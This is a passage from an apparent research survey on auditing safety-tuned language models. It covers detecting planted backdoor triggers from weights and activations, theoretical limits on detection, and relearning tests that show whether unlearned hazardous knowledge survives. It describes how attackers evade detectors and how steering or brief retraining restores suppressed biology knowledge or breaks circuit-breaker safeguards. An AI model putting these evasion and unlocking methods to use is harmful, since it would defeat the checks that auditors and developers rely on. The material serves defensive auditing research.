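The measurements are also imprecise. Messenger estimated how much each separation would vary with different prompt pairs, and in 26 of 42 cases the 95 percent interval included the pass mark of 3.5. The scanner classified 10 of the 14 models correctly when the thresholds for each were set from the other 13. Models with a larger separation tended to answer fewer harmful requests (the correlation was −0.55), but the relation was weaker and no longer statistically significant when Messenger compared only the rank order.

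### What a cluster of harmful prompts can show

A large separation is some evidence that a model has had refusal training. The Llama chat model separates harmful from harmless prompts far better than its base model does, which agrees with the artificial-language experiments of Jain, Lubana and colleagues, in which safety tuning moved unsafe requests into a cluster of their own. But the chat model has also had a great deal of other training, which could explain some of the difference. The separation can also remain after a model has stopped refusing, as it does in DarkIdol.

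The separation gives no information about whether a capability survives. It is 0.69 in the base Llama model and 5.67 in the chat model made from it, but this doesn't suggest that the base model knows less about explosives. The scanner measures how differently the model represents two kinds of request, and a model can recognise a dangerous question without being able to answer it. After refusal training, one of the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues built would probably also put questions about dangerous viruses in a separate cluster, although it had never learned the answers.

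The scanner also cannot rule out a hidden trigger. None of its prompts contains one, and a model with a planted unlock is trained to treat prompts without the trigger just as a clean model does. The SUDO model would refuse the question about explosives and should have a normal separation. An auditor who already had a candidate phrase could add it to the harmful prompts and see whether their activations moved toward those of the harmless prompts. But Jain, Lubana and colleagues found that successful jailbreaks also cause this movement, so it would not show that anybody had planted the phrase.

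Unlearned models are likely to produce even more distinct clusters. RMU trains a model to move its activations on forget-set text toward one random vector, so the activations for a sample with enough text on the subject should split into two groups. The auditor could then identify what triggers the suppression, but the developer had already announced that. The clusters would look the same whether the facts about viruses were gone or still in the layers that the training left unchanged.

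## Reading the difference between base and tuned weights

Activation methods can reveal a trigger only if the trigger is somewhere in the sample. Tuning changes the weights permanently, so the weight difference may contain a trace of the trigger even if nobody ever types it. The difference is hard to read because it is as large as the model itself, with seven billion numbers for a model with seven billion parameters.

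### Twenty directions per matrix

Zhong and Raghunathan's method, WeightWatch, reduces the weight difference to about a thousand directions. It uses singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple terms, sorted from largest to smallest:

$$\Delta W=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_iv_i^{\top},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta W\,a=\sum_i\sigma_i\,(v_i\cdot a)\,u_i$$

Each term multiplies the component of the incoming activation $a$ along $v_i$ by $\sigma_i$ and adds the result to the output along $u_i$. If $\sigma_1=5$, an ordinary token with $v_1\cdot a=0.02$ adds 0.1 along $u_1$, while a trigger with $v_1\cdot a=0.8$ adds 4.

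There is a simple reason to expect a trigger to have a large term of its own. If training repeatedly adjusts a matrix $M$ to change its response to one fixed input $v$, every gradient step adds a multiple of $v^{\top}$ on the right. After $T$ steps with learning rate $\eta$ and output gradients $g_t$,

$$M_T-M_0=-\eta\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T}g_t\Big)v^{\top}$$

The whole change is then a single term. This is only an intuition, because real tuning involves thousands of different inputs, but all the poisoned examples in a tuning set do share the trigger.

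The method has four steps:

1. In each layer, take the weight difference for the two matrices that write their results back into the model's activations, one in the attention block and one in the feed-forward block.
2. Keep the 20 output directions $u_i$ with the largest $\sigma_i$ from each matrix. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 such directions. (The monitor ignores the last three layers, which caused numerical problems.)
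3. Calibrate on ordinary chat. For each direction, record the lowest and highest cosine similarity with the activations of any token, keeping separate ranges for the user's tokens and the model's.
4. Flag a new input if any token falls outside any range by more than 0.01, then widen the range to include it.

If calibration gave a direction the range −0.10 to 0.15, a token with a similarity of 0.42 would raise the alarm.

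Zhong and Raghunathan also derive an upper bound on the false alarm rate. If $n-1$ ordinary conversations have set a range, the next one is equally likely to rank anywhere among all $n$, so it has a $1/n$ chance of setting a new maximum and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With $t$ ranges, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about $2t/n$. For 29 layers, two ranges per direction and 45,000 conversations, this comes to about 10 percent. The measured rates were much lower, probably because of the 0.01 margin and because many directions go out of range together.

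### Results on nine kinds of backdoor

Zhong and Raghunathan calibrated their method on 50,000 conversations, two thirds from real user logs and one third from synthetic dialogues, and held back a tenth to measure false alarms. They then tested models that comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. Some of these models had low-rank tuning (LoRA), which trains a small addition to each matrix, and others had full tuning, which changes every weight. The rest came from the competition that Rando and colleagues ran, where the poisoning happened during reinforcement learning.

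| Tuning | Trigger | Flagged before the reply | Flagged by the end of the reply | False alarms on chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | One rare word | 100% | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | Three words together | 100% | 100% | 0.38% |
| LoRA | Any of three words | 27.27% | 66.67% | 0.24% |
| LoRA | "Current year: 2024" | 100% | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA | "Discussing OpenAI" | 96.97% | 100% | 0.20% |
| Full | One rare word | 82.08% | 98.59% | 0.97% |
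| Full | Two words together | 37.51% | 56.43% | 1.04% |
| Full | Either of two words | 46.94% | 72.59% | 1.04% |
| Reinforcement learning | A secret string | 99.74% | 99.81% | 0.70% |

The method flagged between 56 and 100 percent of triggered inputs, with false alarms on at most 1.04 percent of ordinary conversations. The last row is the most relevant to safety tuning because those five models had refusal training with a planted unlock trigger. In nearly every case, the alarm came before the model generated any text.

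Full tuning gave worse results, but the averages somewhat understate the detection rate. They include checkpoints from steps 100 and 200 of training, and Zhong and Raghunathan say the backdoors formed around step 250. Counting only the later checkpoints raises the rate from 56 to 72 percent for two words together and from 73 to 80 percent for either of two words. Even then, the results are erratic. One model had 46 percent of its triggered inputs flagged at step 300 and all of them at step 400.

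The weak LoRA result may instead come partly from the choice of trigger words. Two of the three, "2024" and "OpenAI", are common in real chat logs, so calibration may have stretched the normal range to include them. With three invented words instead, the share flagged before the reply rose from 27 to 53 percent. The share flagged by the end of the reply rose only from 67 to 70 percent, so common words can't be the whole reason.

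All these figures are for a trigger's first appearance. The range widens after each alarm, so a second use of the same trigger might pass. A trigger that somebody used during calibration would also become part of the normal range. An auditor should therefore keep the ranges fixed after calibration and review the conversations that set them.

### Forgotten topics, and what steering adds

The same tool works on unlearned models if questions about the forgotten subject replace the triggered prompts. Zhong and Raghunathan tested three models: one fine-tuned on altered facts about Harry Potter, the Zephyr-7B model that unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity through RMU, and a circuit-breaker model. They removed conversations about the unlearned content from the calibration chat. An auditor can do the same because the developer has said what the model should have forgotten.

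| Model | Flagged before the reply | Flagged by the end of the reply | False alarms on chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 86.00% | 91.00% | 1.79% |
| RMU | 34.17% | 36.21% | 0.74% |
| Circuit breakers | 89.17% | 95.42% | 0.90% |

Zhong and Raghunathan don't explain the low figure for RMU. It may be low because RMU usually changes only a few layers, as in the models that Dang and colleagues trained, and most of the monitored directions would then have no connection with the unlearning.

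A flag here only identifies the suppressing condition. As with the altered MMLU questions, it is not evidence that the knowledge survives.

Steering provides the missing evidence. When a direction $u$ goes out of range, the program removes that component from the activations before the next layer receives them, and goes on removing it for the rest of the reply:

$$a\ \leftarrow\ a-(a\cdot u)\,u$$

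If unlearning had only added a disruptive signal along $u$, this should cancel it. The table gives the RMU model's percent accuracy.

| Test | Original model | Unlearned | Steered, 0.94% false alarms | Steered, 8.54% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 | 31.2 | 39.7 | 56.2 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 | 28.2 | 31.4 | 34.3 |
| MMLU | 58.1 | 57.1 | 56.5 | 57.0 |

With narrower ranges, which make the program intervene more often, the model regained 25.0 of the 32.5 points (77 percent) it had lost in biology and 39 percent of those it had lost in cybersecurity. In conversation, it gave coherent answers where it had previously produced nonsense tokens.

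This is strong evidence that tuning suppressed the model's biology knowledge. The directions came from the weights and ordinary chat, without any test questions, and deleting a component can't supply facts about viruses, so the facts must have been in the tuned model already. The evidence would be stronger with a control that applies the same steering to a model that never learned the subject, which should leave its score near 25. Dang and colleagues also recovered almost the whole biology score by deleting directions, but they found theirs by comparing activations.

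The cybersecurity result is harder to interpret because the missing 61 percent might be gone from the weights or might depend on directions outside the 20 that the method keeps.

Steering largely failed on the Harry Potter model. Asked about Aragog, a giant spider in the books, the steered model named Harry Potter but credited the series to R. L. Stine and placed the spider on an invented planet. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that training on false facts changed the model more deeply, at the level of its beliefs. That is plausible, but a failed recovery can't establish it, because another method might still recover the facts.

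The circuit-breaker model's safeguards failed more completely. In a standard test of harmful requests, forcing the model to begin its reply with a compliant opening had never worked, but adding steering raised the success rate to 82 percent. This is consistent with the description of circuit breakers as rerouting activations. Another language model scored the answers for compliance, not correctness.

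### The method does not name the trigger in advance

An auditor can also use WeightWatch without suspecting a particular trigger or topic. The auditor runs a large body of chat through the model and reads the conversations that set the highest or lowest value for at least one direction. For the Harry Potter model, 94 of these conversations, or 1.8 percent, mentioned Harry Potter. For each of five other models, between one and four did.

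Zhong and Raghunathan also ran a million conversations through three widely used chat models. Jailbreak attempts were among the most extreme conversations for all three, probably because of refusal training. For OLMo 7B, so were requests to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney. The researchers traced these requests to the model's tuning data, which is public. The requests made up 1.6 percent of the extreme conversations but only 0.1 percent of the tuning data. An unusual direction may therefore be a harmless result of tuning, and an auditor has to read the conversations to tell.

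A trigger can appear among the extremes only if someone has used it. If one conversation in ten million contains it, a sample of a million has about a 10 percent chance of including it. WeightWatch therefore works well for monitoring a model in use, or for checking a candidate phrase from another tool. An auditor who has only the weights can't use it to find the trigger.

(An attacker can also evade the method by rearranging the tuned model so that its weights no longer line up with the base model's. Zhong and Raghunathan note that the weight difference would then be suspiciously large.)

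### Naming a trigger token from the weights

Khilar's statistic for ranking tokens, published in November 2026, is meant to identify the trigger without running the suspect model. It uses the difference between the suspect's weights and those of a trusted clean fine-tune, not those of the base model.

By the time a token reaches the sixth layer, the earlier layers have transformed its representation, so Khilar first measures what each token has become at each layer. This uses only the base model, which the auditor trusts, and averages over five neutral sentence openings such as "In the year". Call the result $x_l[k]$ for token $k$ at layer $l$. The raw score is then

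$$r_l(k)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal M_l|}\sum_{M\in\mathcal M_l}\big\lVert\Delta W_l^{M}\,x_l[k]\big\rVert$$

where $\mathcal M_l$ is a group of matrices that take in the token's representation, in either the attention or the feed-forward block.

Raw scores depend mostly on the base model, as the high correlation between unrelated clean fine-tunes showed. Khilar therefore computes the same score for every pair of clean fine-tunes, which gives each token an average $\mu_l(k)$ and a standard deviation $s_l(k)$, and converts the suspect's score to a standard score:

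$$z_l(k)=\frac{r_l(k)-\mu_l(k)}{s_l(k)}$$

Suppose one token has a raw score of 5.0, a clean average of 4.9 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so its standard score is 0.2. Another has a raw score of 2.6, a clean average of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so its standard score is 6. The second token is the suspicious one, although its raw score is lower.

The program ranks tokens by their highest standard score in the first nine layers and returns the top one that has at least three letters and no punctuation. In one comparison, standard scores recovered the trigger in all three cases and raw scores in none.

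Khilar fixed the whole procedure in writing before testing it on new triggers. The procedure returned a token from the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. The test was demanding because the training data also contained decoy phrases that shared a word with the trigger but had honest answers. For "Quartz ledger:", the decoys included "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:".

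The 14 models use only six trigger phrases, each made of two words and a colon, and all have the same payload, which is to agree with a user's wrong suggestion about a capital city. The largest model in the main tests has half a billion parameters. In an earlier trial at 1.5 billion, the trigger's token ranked between 370th and 666th by raw score, and Khilar never ran the standard score at that size.

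The statistic also measures something that accompanies the backdoor rather than its mechanism. When Khilar reset all the scanned weights to their base values, the attack success rate was still 0.97. In another case, further training had destroyed the backdoor, but the method still ranked the trigger first. The auditor therefore has to run the model to find out whether a recovered token still has any effect.

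When attackers avoided training the earliest layers, the method still named a correct token in 12 of 14 models. An attacker who knows the statistic can evade detection much better by training against it. When Khilar did this, trigger recovery fell from two of two models to none, while the attack success rate stayed at 1.00 and ordinary accuracy did not change. In each of these models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one place in the network, but not in the combined ranking. Reporting the top candidate from each place would have found it, but nobody has measured how many false positives that would produce.

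No experiment has applied Khilar's statistic to safety tuning. A fixed phrase that unlocks a refusal-trained model looks like the most promising case, provided the clean fine-tunes have had the same refusal training. Unlearning is less promising. In an example where steering restored an RMU model's biology answers, Zhong and Raghunathan list directions from the output matrices of feed-forward blocks, and the statistic does not use those matrices.

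### Why large models are harder

Most of the TrojAI programme's methods for detecting backdoors from weights alone use a classifier. The developers collect many models known to be clean or poisoned, summarise each model's weights in statistics such as averages, extremes and singular values, and train the classifier to tell the two groups apart. Reese and colleagues report an AUC of 0.99 for one such method on small malware detectors and 0.95 on a round of language-processing models, but only 0.75 on object detectors.

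Subtracting a reference model raised the AUC of another team's classifier from 0.90 to 0.97 on question-answering models, with the other settings unchanged. On one round of object detectors, the classifier did little better than guessing with or without the subtraction (0.52 and 0.55), while the best competing method reached 0.93.

When the researchers held the data set and the type of trigger fixed, detection became less accurate as models grew. They attribute this to spare capacity. Adding a backdoor to a small network that needs all its weights for its main task requires conspicuous changes, whereas in a large network the same effect can be spread over many tiny changes. They caution that larger models also yield more statistics, so the classifier needs more examples to learn from, and that different architectures are not strictly comparable. They still conclude overall that weight analysis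 degrades significantly on large, complex models. Khilar cites a similar result for another detector, whose AUC fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion.

This is compatible with WeightWatch's very good results on models of about seven billion parameters, because WeightWatch has a much easier task. The TrojAI classifiers have to classify a model without any input, while WeightWatch uses the weights only to choose where to look, then detects the trigger when it appears in an input. Its success therefore gives little reason to expect that classifying a model from its weights alone would be reliable at this size.

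The classifiers also return only a probability that a model has a backdoor, without a phrase or topic that an auditor could check. They need a large labelled collection of models to learn from, and nobody appears to have built one for auditing safety tuning, where the clean examples would be unlearned models and the poisoned examples would be unlearned models with a planted unlock.

### Training a second model to copy the first

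Activation-matched fine-tuning, which Haselhorst and colleagues introduced in September 2026, makes the comparison indirectly and does not require the suspect's exact base model. The auditor takes a public model believed to be clean and trains it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about ten thousand ordinary prompts:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{l}\big\lVert h_l^{\theta}(x)-h_l^{s}(x)\big\rVert^2$$

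Here $h_l^{s}$ is the suspect's activation vector at layer $l$ for the last token of the prompt, $h_l^{\theta}$ is the copy's, and $N$ is the number of prompts. The copy learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not the hidden behaviour, because none of the prompts trigger it. The auditor then gives both models new prompts and looks for those on which their activations still differ.

The method's main advantage is that the disagreement extends to prompts near the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts on different subjects, using the same groups for every model. In the model that quotes Voldemort when a user is obsessed with Harry Potter, plain questions about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average, even though they don't activate the backdoor. Expressions of obsession with another fictional franchise scored 2.7. An auditor reading the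 top of the list would have a good idea of what to try next. A language model wrote the groups without being told about any backdoor, but the researchers asked for a few on subjects close to the triggers, so a random collection of prompts might be less useful for finding them.

Two of the models from Rando and colleagues' competition unlock when a prompt ends in a secret, meaningless string. Prompts with the string scored very high, at 65 and 95 standard deviations, but nobody could get closer to the string by trying related subjects. The comparison for these models also started from a public model that had been instruction-tuned separately. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that two such models will disagree about harmful requests anyway, because each has learned to refuse in its own way. An auditor might therefore mistake the effects of refusal training for tampering.

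Two other tests address suppression more directly. One used a model that answers multiple-choice questions almost at random unless it sees a password. Questions without the password stood out by about 12.7 standard deviations, so the method identified the suppressing condition without being given the password. It would probably also pick out virology questions in an unlearned model. As with WeightWatch, this would show where the model behaves unusually but not whether it still has the ability.

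In the other test, the researchers looked for political censorship in two Chinese models, Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-7B, where they had planted no backdoors. Prompts on politically sensitive subjects scored 5.0 standard deviations above the average in Qwen and 0.9 in DeepSeek, far below most of the planted backdoors. The comparison can't establish that anyone intended the censorship, but it suggests that results on deliberately poisoned models overstate how easy it is to detect conditional behaviour that comes from ordinary training.

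Hiding a backdoor from this method appears to make the backdoor less reliable. When Haselhorst and colleagues penalised the Harry Potter model for differing from the public one, its backdoor went from working every time to working less than half the time, and with the mildest penalty the Harry Potter prompts still ranked ninth of 518. They tried this on only one backdoor. They also found that the signal appeared within the first few dozen steps of training, before the backdoor worked reliably, so here too a detectable trace does not prove that the trigger works.

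All the models in these tests have between seven and nine billion parameters. The output is a ranking of prompts, and a person has to work out the trigger from it.

### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Better statistics might overcome some of these limits, but theorems limit what any efficient test can do. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* describes two ways to plant a backdoor. The first uses a digital signature scheme, in which only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone can check the signature. The attacker adds a signature check to the model, so that the backdoor activates only for inputs with a valid signature. Someone who can only send inputs to the model has no realistic chance of producing a valid signature.

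An auditor with the weights might notice the check that the first construction adds, so the second construction is a greater threat to weight comparison. It applies to a simple kind of network that learns on top of randomly chosen features. The attacker uses the prescribed training algorithm and data, and tampers only with the random numbers. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, even someone with the architecture, the weights and all the training data cannot detect the backdoor. The result does not cover the tuning of a large language model, although Khilar cites later work that extends undetectability to pretrained image models.

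Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, replies that such constructions depend on how the attacker installs the backdoor. In the usual attack on a language model, the attacker supplies poisoned examples, and ordinary training on them installs the backdoor. The model can then learn the rule that decides which inputs are triggers only from the labels, meaning which examples have the payload as their answer.

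The argument is short. If training on labelled examples produces a model that responds to new triggers and ignores other inputs, that training has learned the rule from examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training and obtain a model that recognises triggers equally well. Let $V(x)$ be 1 if $x$ is a trigger and 0 otherwise, and let $h(x)$ be 1 if the trained model produces the payload on $x$. If it misses a share $\varepsilon_1$ of triggers and misfires on a share $\varepsilon_0$ of other inputs, then

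$$\Pr[h(x)\neq V(x)]\ =\ \varepsilon_1\Pr[V(x)=1]+\varepsilon_0\Pr[V(x)=0]$$

If a backdoor misses 5 percent of triggers and misfires on 2 percent of other inputs, the defender's copy is wrong 3.5 percent of the time on an equal mix of triggered and other inputs. So a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the attacker to install this way.

Kaneko tested this on four chat models of seven to nine billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the trigger rule depended on a secret key. In the easy version, the input was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. The attackers' models learned this rule with 86 to 94 percent accuracy, and the defenders' models reached 85 to 93 percent. In the hard version, the rule multiplied all 16 numbers by secret weights, added the results and took the remainder after division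 by 1,024. The attackers' and defenders' models both stayed at about 50 percent, which is chance. The attackers' models had memorised most of their training examples but could not recognise new triggers.

The main difficulty is getting labelled examples. Kaneko assumes that the defender has a representative set of triggers and other inputs, and proves nothing about how to get one. An auditor of safety tuning could easily collect examples of the suppressing condition by sending requests and noting which ones the model refuses, but would have no examples of an unknown unlock trigger.

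One of Kaneko's experiments did start without them. It used PICCOLO, the trigger search from the TrojAI programme, to propose inputs, and labelled each input by whether the poisoned model produced its payload. When the trigger was one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. When the trigger required ten strings together, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. But the payload was a fixed sentence, which is easier to search for than the varied answers an unlock trigger releases.

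The two results therefore apply to different attackers. A company that tunes a model with its own code on somebody else's data faces roughly the attacker that Kaneko describes. Somebody who downloads a finished model can't rule out edited weights, tampered random numbers or a training objective that uses the trigger directly, and the reply covers none of these. The attack that defeated Khilar's statistic without a trade-off is of this second kind, because it used the trigger in the objective as well as in the labels. Khilar presents the successful recoveries as an instance of Kaneko's claim, but they fit it only loosely, because Kaneko shows that a defender can learn the rule from labelled examples, not that anyone can read it from the weights.

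An auditor can look for a surviving capability without finding the trigger that unlocks it, because even a perfectly hidden trigger works only if the capability is still somewhere in the weights. Steering, for example, restored most of the RMU model's biology capability without a trigger.

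## Testing whether the hidden behaviour can be brought back

Backdoor detectors mostly find what makes the tuned model behave differently, such as a phrase, a topic or a direction in the weights. Finding one of these doesn't show whether the model still has the capability, since a model can react oddly to virus names without knowing any virology. The direct way to find out is to try to bring the capability back. Steering with directions from the weights did so in an RMU model. A relearning test is simpler, because the auditor doesn't have to know how the capability might be hidden. The auditor trains the model a little more and checks whether it regains facts that the extra training didn't contain.

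### How a relearning test works

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) introduced a version of this test with separate facts for training and testing. An attacker fine-tunes the model on some of the supposedly unlearned facts, then tries to recover others that don't overlap with them, as described in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (Sondej, Yang and colleagues, 2025). If the other facts come back, the fine-tuning can't have supplied them. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the early results, that training on unrelated subjects such as chemistry could undo the unlearning of exam questions about business.

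An auditor could run the test as follows:

1. Collect questions on the suppressed subject and split them into a training part and a held-out part. Knowing the training answers should not help anyone guess the held-out ones.
2. Fine-tune the suspect model briefly on the training part. Fine-tune a second copy on text that has nothing to do with the subject.
3. Score both copies on the held-out questions every few steps, up to a fixed number of steps, and repeat with several learning rates.
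4. Do the same with a model that never learned the subject, and with the base model.

The base model is the ceiling. The never-taught model is the baseline, because the training alone can raise scores, for instance by teaching the format of the test.

Measuring recovery at every step of retraining matters because scores can rise and fall, so a single measurement could miss the peak. The BLUR benchmark had suggested that retraining recovers more when its text is closer in topic to the forgotten material, but it measured recovery after one pass through each set of text, so larger sets gave the model more updates. When Yoon, Hong and colleagues gave every set the same number of steps and took the highest score along the way, most of the advantage of on-topic text disappeared. In a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, even "Lorem ipsum" filler worked about as well as passages about Harry Potter.

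Recovery was measured by how much the wording overlapped with the original model's answers, so some of it may only show that the model is writing fluently again. Taking the highest of several noisy scores also biases the result upward, which is another reason to treat the control model in exactly the same way.

### A hypothetical example

Suppose a developer reports that a model has unlearned virology (all numbers here are invented). The base model answers 64 percent of 400 held-out four-option questions correctly, both before and after extra training, and the unlearned model answers 28 percent correctly. The auditor then fine-tunes the unlearned model on 100 other virology questions. The table shows two possible results, in percent correct.

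| Training steps | Model never taught virology | Suspect, if suppressed | Suspect, if removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | 28 | 28 |
| 10 | 28 | 47 | 28 |
| 50 | 30 | 60 | 31 |
| 200 | 33 | 62 | 34 |

Let $s$, $c$ and $b$ be the scores of the suspect, the never-taught model and the base model after $t$ steps. The share of the lost capability that has returned is

$$R(t)=\frac{s(t)-c(t)}{b(t)-c(t)}$$

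At step 50, this fraction is 30/34 (88 percent) if the knowledge was suppressed and 1/34 (3 percent) if it was gone. With 400 questions, the standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 3.3 points, so a one-point lead is noise and the auditor should look for a lead of at least six or seven points.

At step 0 the two models score the same, so the ordinary test couldn't tell them apart. If the never-taught model had also reached 60, the training questions would have revealed the held-out answers, and the retraining test would be useless.

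A flat curve is weaker evidence than a steep one, because the knowledge may be gone or the auditor may have used the wrong text or too low a learning rate.

Another version of the test is closer to the definition of removal. The auditor trains both models on the subject itself and counts how much text each needs to reach the base model's score. If the suspect model needs 50,000 tokens and the never-taught model needs 5 million, most of the knowledge was still in the suspect model.

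### Retraining with similar wording

The choice of text can determine the result. Yoon, Hong and colleagues used TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They took a Llama-2 chat model that had learned about all 200 and made it unlearn ten. Nobody can guess an invented author's name, so the experiment is informative even without a control model that was never taught about these authors.

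In the test, the model had to give the full names of ten authors from their places and dates of birth. One relearning set contained other questions about the same ten authors. The second contained questions about the full names of different authors, worded much like the test questions.

In one comparison, 23 steps of training on the similarly worded questions brought back 80 percent of the names, while 47 steps on the on-topic questions brought back none. The rates are all multiples of 10 percent, so the test probably had about ten names. The on-topic questions contained the missing names; one asks where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. The similarly worded questions were about other authors, so the names that came back must have been in the weights.

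The researchers found that unlearning had mainly suppressed the stock phrasing of the answers. When they supplied the opening "The full name of the fictitious author born in Kuwait City...", the unlearned model completed it with the right name about 90 percent of the time. This test requires no retraining, and an auditor can try it in minutes.

Paraphrasing the forget-set questions before unlearning made the names much harder to bring back. After 50 steps of unlearning on the paraphrases, retraining no longer recovered them. Supplying the opening worked 30 percent of the time after 25 steps and never worked at later steps.

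They then compared refusal-style training with unlearning. They trained some models to say "I don't know" or to prefer such answers through DPO, and applied unlearning to others, using gradient ascent or NPO. The refusal-style models stopped giving the names sooner. But when they retrained all the models on the similarly worded questions, the refusal-style models regained nearly all the names within a few steps, while the unlearned models regained consistently fewer.

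Llama-2 had learned these facts through fine-tuning shortly before the unlearning, so knowledge from pretraining might behave differently. In a smaller experiment on pretraining knowledge, the researchers used gradient ascent to make Zephyr-7B unlearn biomedical text, including a passage about two enzymes. They then retrained it on sentences from the passage with the key terms replaced by nonsense; for example, a zinc ion became a "baroque" ion. After about 24 steps, the model answered questions about the enzymes almost as well as before unlearning.

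An auditor who had retrained the Llama-2 model using only on-topic questions would have concluded that the names were gone. It is safer to try several kinds of text, including some that copies the likely wording of the forget set.

### Retraining on part of the forget set

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, retrained unlearned models on 10 or 30 percent of the forget set and scored them on the rest. They also retrained the models on 1,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction-following dataset. They used facts from two datasets, FaithUn and TOFU. FaithUn has three-option questions about celebrity facts that a model knows from pretraining. For TOFU, they measured how much of the correct answer's wording the model reproduced.

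The table gives results for Llama-3.2-3B, which scored 91.9 on FaithUn and 90.4 on TOFU before unlearning. Gradient difference is gradient ascent with a retain term.

| Method | FaithUn, after 10% of the forget set | FaithUn, after Alpaca | TOFU, after 10% of the forget set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68.4 | 16.7 | 48.7 |
| Gradient difference | 48.1 | 33.3 | 45.4 |
| DPO | 31.6 | 15.3 | 87.4 |
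| RMU | 52.6 | 14.3 | 88.0 |
| SSIUU (the researchers' own) | 14.8 | 13.3 | 31.8 |

Yang and colleagues measure recovery in all the FaithUn scores from zero, which is an artefact of how they selected the questions. They stopped unlearning when accuracy reached the level of guessing, then kept only the questions the model got wrong. A model that guessed again would get about 33 percent of these right. Gradient ascent and RMU therefore show real recovery in the first column of results, and gradient difference probably does too, but no method does in the Alpaca column. With a second model, Qwen-2.5, gradient ascent reached 63.6 percent after Alpaca, the only clear recovery from unrelated text.

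The samples also seem to be small. A score of 68.42 percent is what 13 correct answers out of 19 would give.

The DPO model recovered far more than the gradient ascent model on TOFU, as Yoon, Hong and colleagues would predict, but it recovered less on FaithUn. So it isn't settled whether refusal-style training is always easier to undo. This may depend on whether the model learned the facts in pretraining or in recent fine-tuning.

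The researchers also looked for suppression inside the models. They measured each neuron's influence on a forgotten answer as

$$A=h\,\frac{\partial P}{\partial h}$$

where $h$ is the neuron's activation and $P$ is the probability of the answer. A positive value means that the neuron pushes the model toward the answer. If unlearning erased a fact, the positive influences should shrink. They did shrink somewhat, but the negative influences grew more. Most of the change therefore came from neurons that had learned to push against the answer, much like the wrappers in earlier experiments. SSIUU penalises this growth, which may be why its models recovered the least.

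Another check needs no retraining. The researchers read predictions from the middle layers of a model unlearned with gradient difference, and compared the probability of the correct answer with that of a random wrong one. In some layers the correct answer was more probable only about 20 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent. A model that had lost the facts couldn't rank the right answer lower so consistently.

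Sondej and colleagues found the same fragility in hundreds of small experiments on models of up to one billion parameters. Almost every method made the model worse at predicting forget-set text, but relearning usually restored this ability immediately. They suggest that unlearning makes the relevant circuits inactive, so further training can't erase them. They therefore train a copy of the model to relearn the material, to reactivate the circuits, and compute the unlearning updates from that copy. They also drop any update that would harm performance on the retain set. This method made relearning harder. However, they retrained their models on the forgotten subject itself, and acknowledge that only a test with separate facts would settle whether the knowledge is gone.

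### How fast an untaught model learns

None of these experiments reports a retraining run on a model that never learned the subject. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, built such models. They trained language models of up to about one billion parameters from scratch, with medicine as the unwanted subject, and compared three approaches:

- **Filtering** removes the most medical documents, making up 20 percent of the training text, before training starts.
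- **Filtering plus RMU** applies RMU to the filtered model after pretraining.
- **Filtering plus suppression during pretraining** interrupts pretraining every 50 steps for one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents.

They then fine-tuned each model on PubMed, a collection of medical research text, until it predicted unseen PubMed text as well as an unfiltered model did. The table shows how many million tokens this took.

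| Parameters | Filtering | Filtering plus RMU | Suppression during pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

The filtering column shows why a relearning test needs a control. The largest filtered model had seen little medical text, yet it caught up after 0.10 million tokens, compared with roughly 20 billion in its pretraining. Without the filtered model's result, an auditor might see the RMU model recover after 0.15 million tokens and conclude that RMU had only hidden its medical knowledge.

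The measure is part of the explanation, because predicting PubMed text well depends partly on style and vocabulary, which a model can learn quickly without learning much medicine. Held-out questions with definite answers would test knowledge better.

The comparison shows only that adding RMU to filtering makes the knowledge a little harder to bring back, requiring between 34 and 47 percent more tokens. It doesn't show whether RMU removes knowledge, because the researchers applied it to a model from which they had already filtered most of the medical content.

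Suppression during pretraining made the largest model about 20 times slower to learn medicine than filtering alone. A model that merely lacked the knowledge should learn as fast as the filtered one, so the speed of relearning also depends on how easily the model can learn the subject. A developer could in principle make a model resistant to retraining while it still had the knowledge, and slow relearning would then look like removal.

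A low score before retraining was a poor predictor of how long the suppression would last. In a model of 113 million parameters, the loss on medical text rose by 10.99 when suppression and pretraining shared optimiser state, but by only 0.47 when each had its own. Both versions still needed about 1.6 times as many tokens to catch up as a model that used filtering alone.

### Deleting the refusal direction

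If an unlearned model's knowledge is hidden behind an ordinary refusal, deleting the refusal direction from its activations should bring the knowledge back. Results from six versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each made to unlearn hazardous biology by a different method, give this idea little support.

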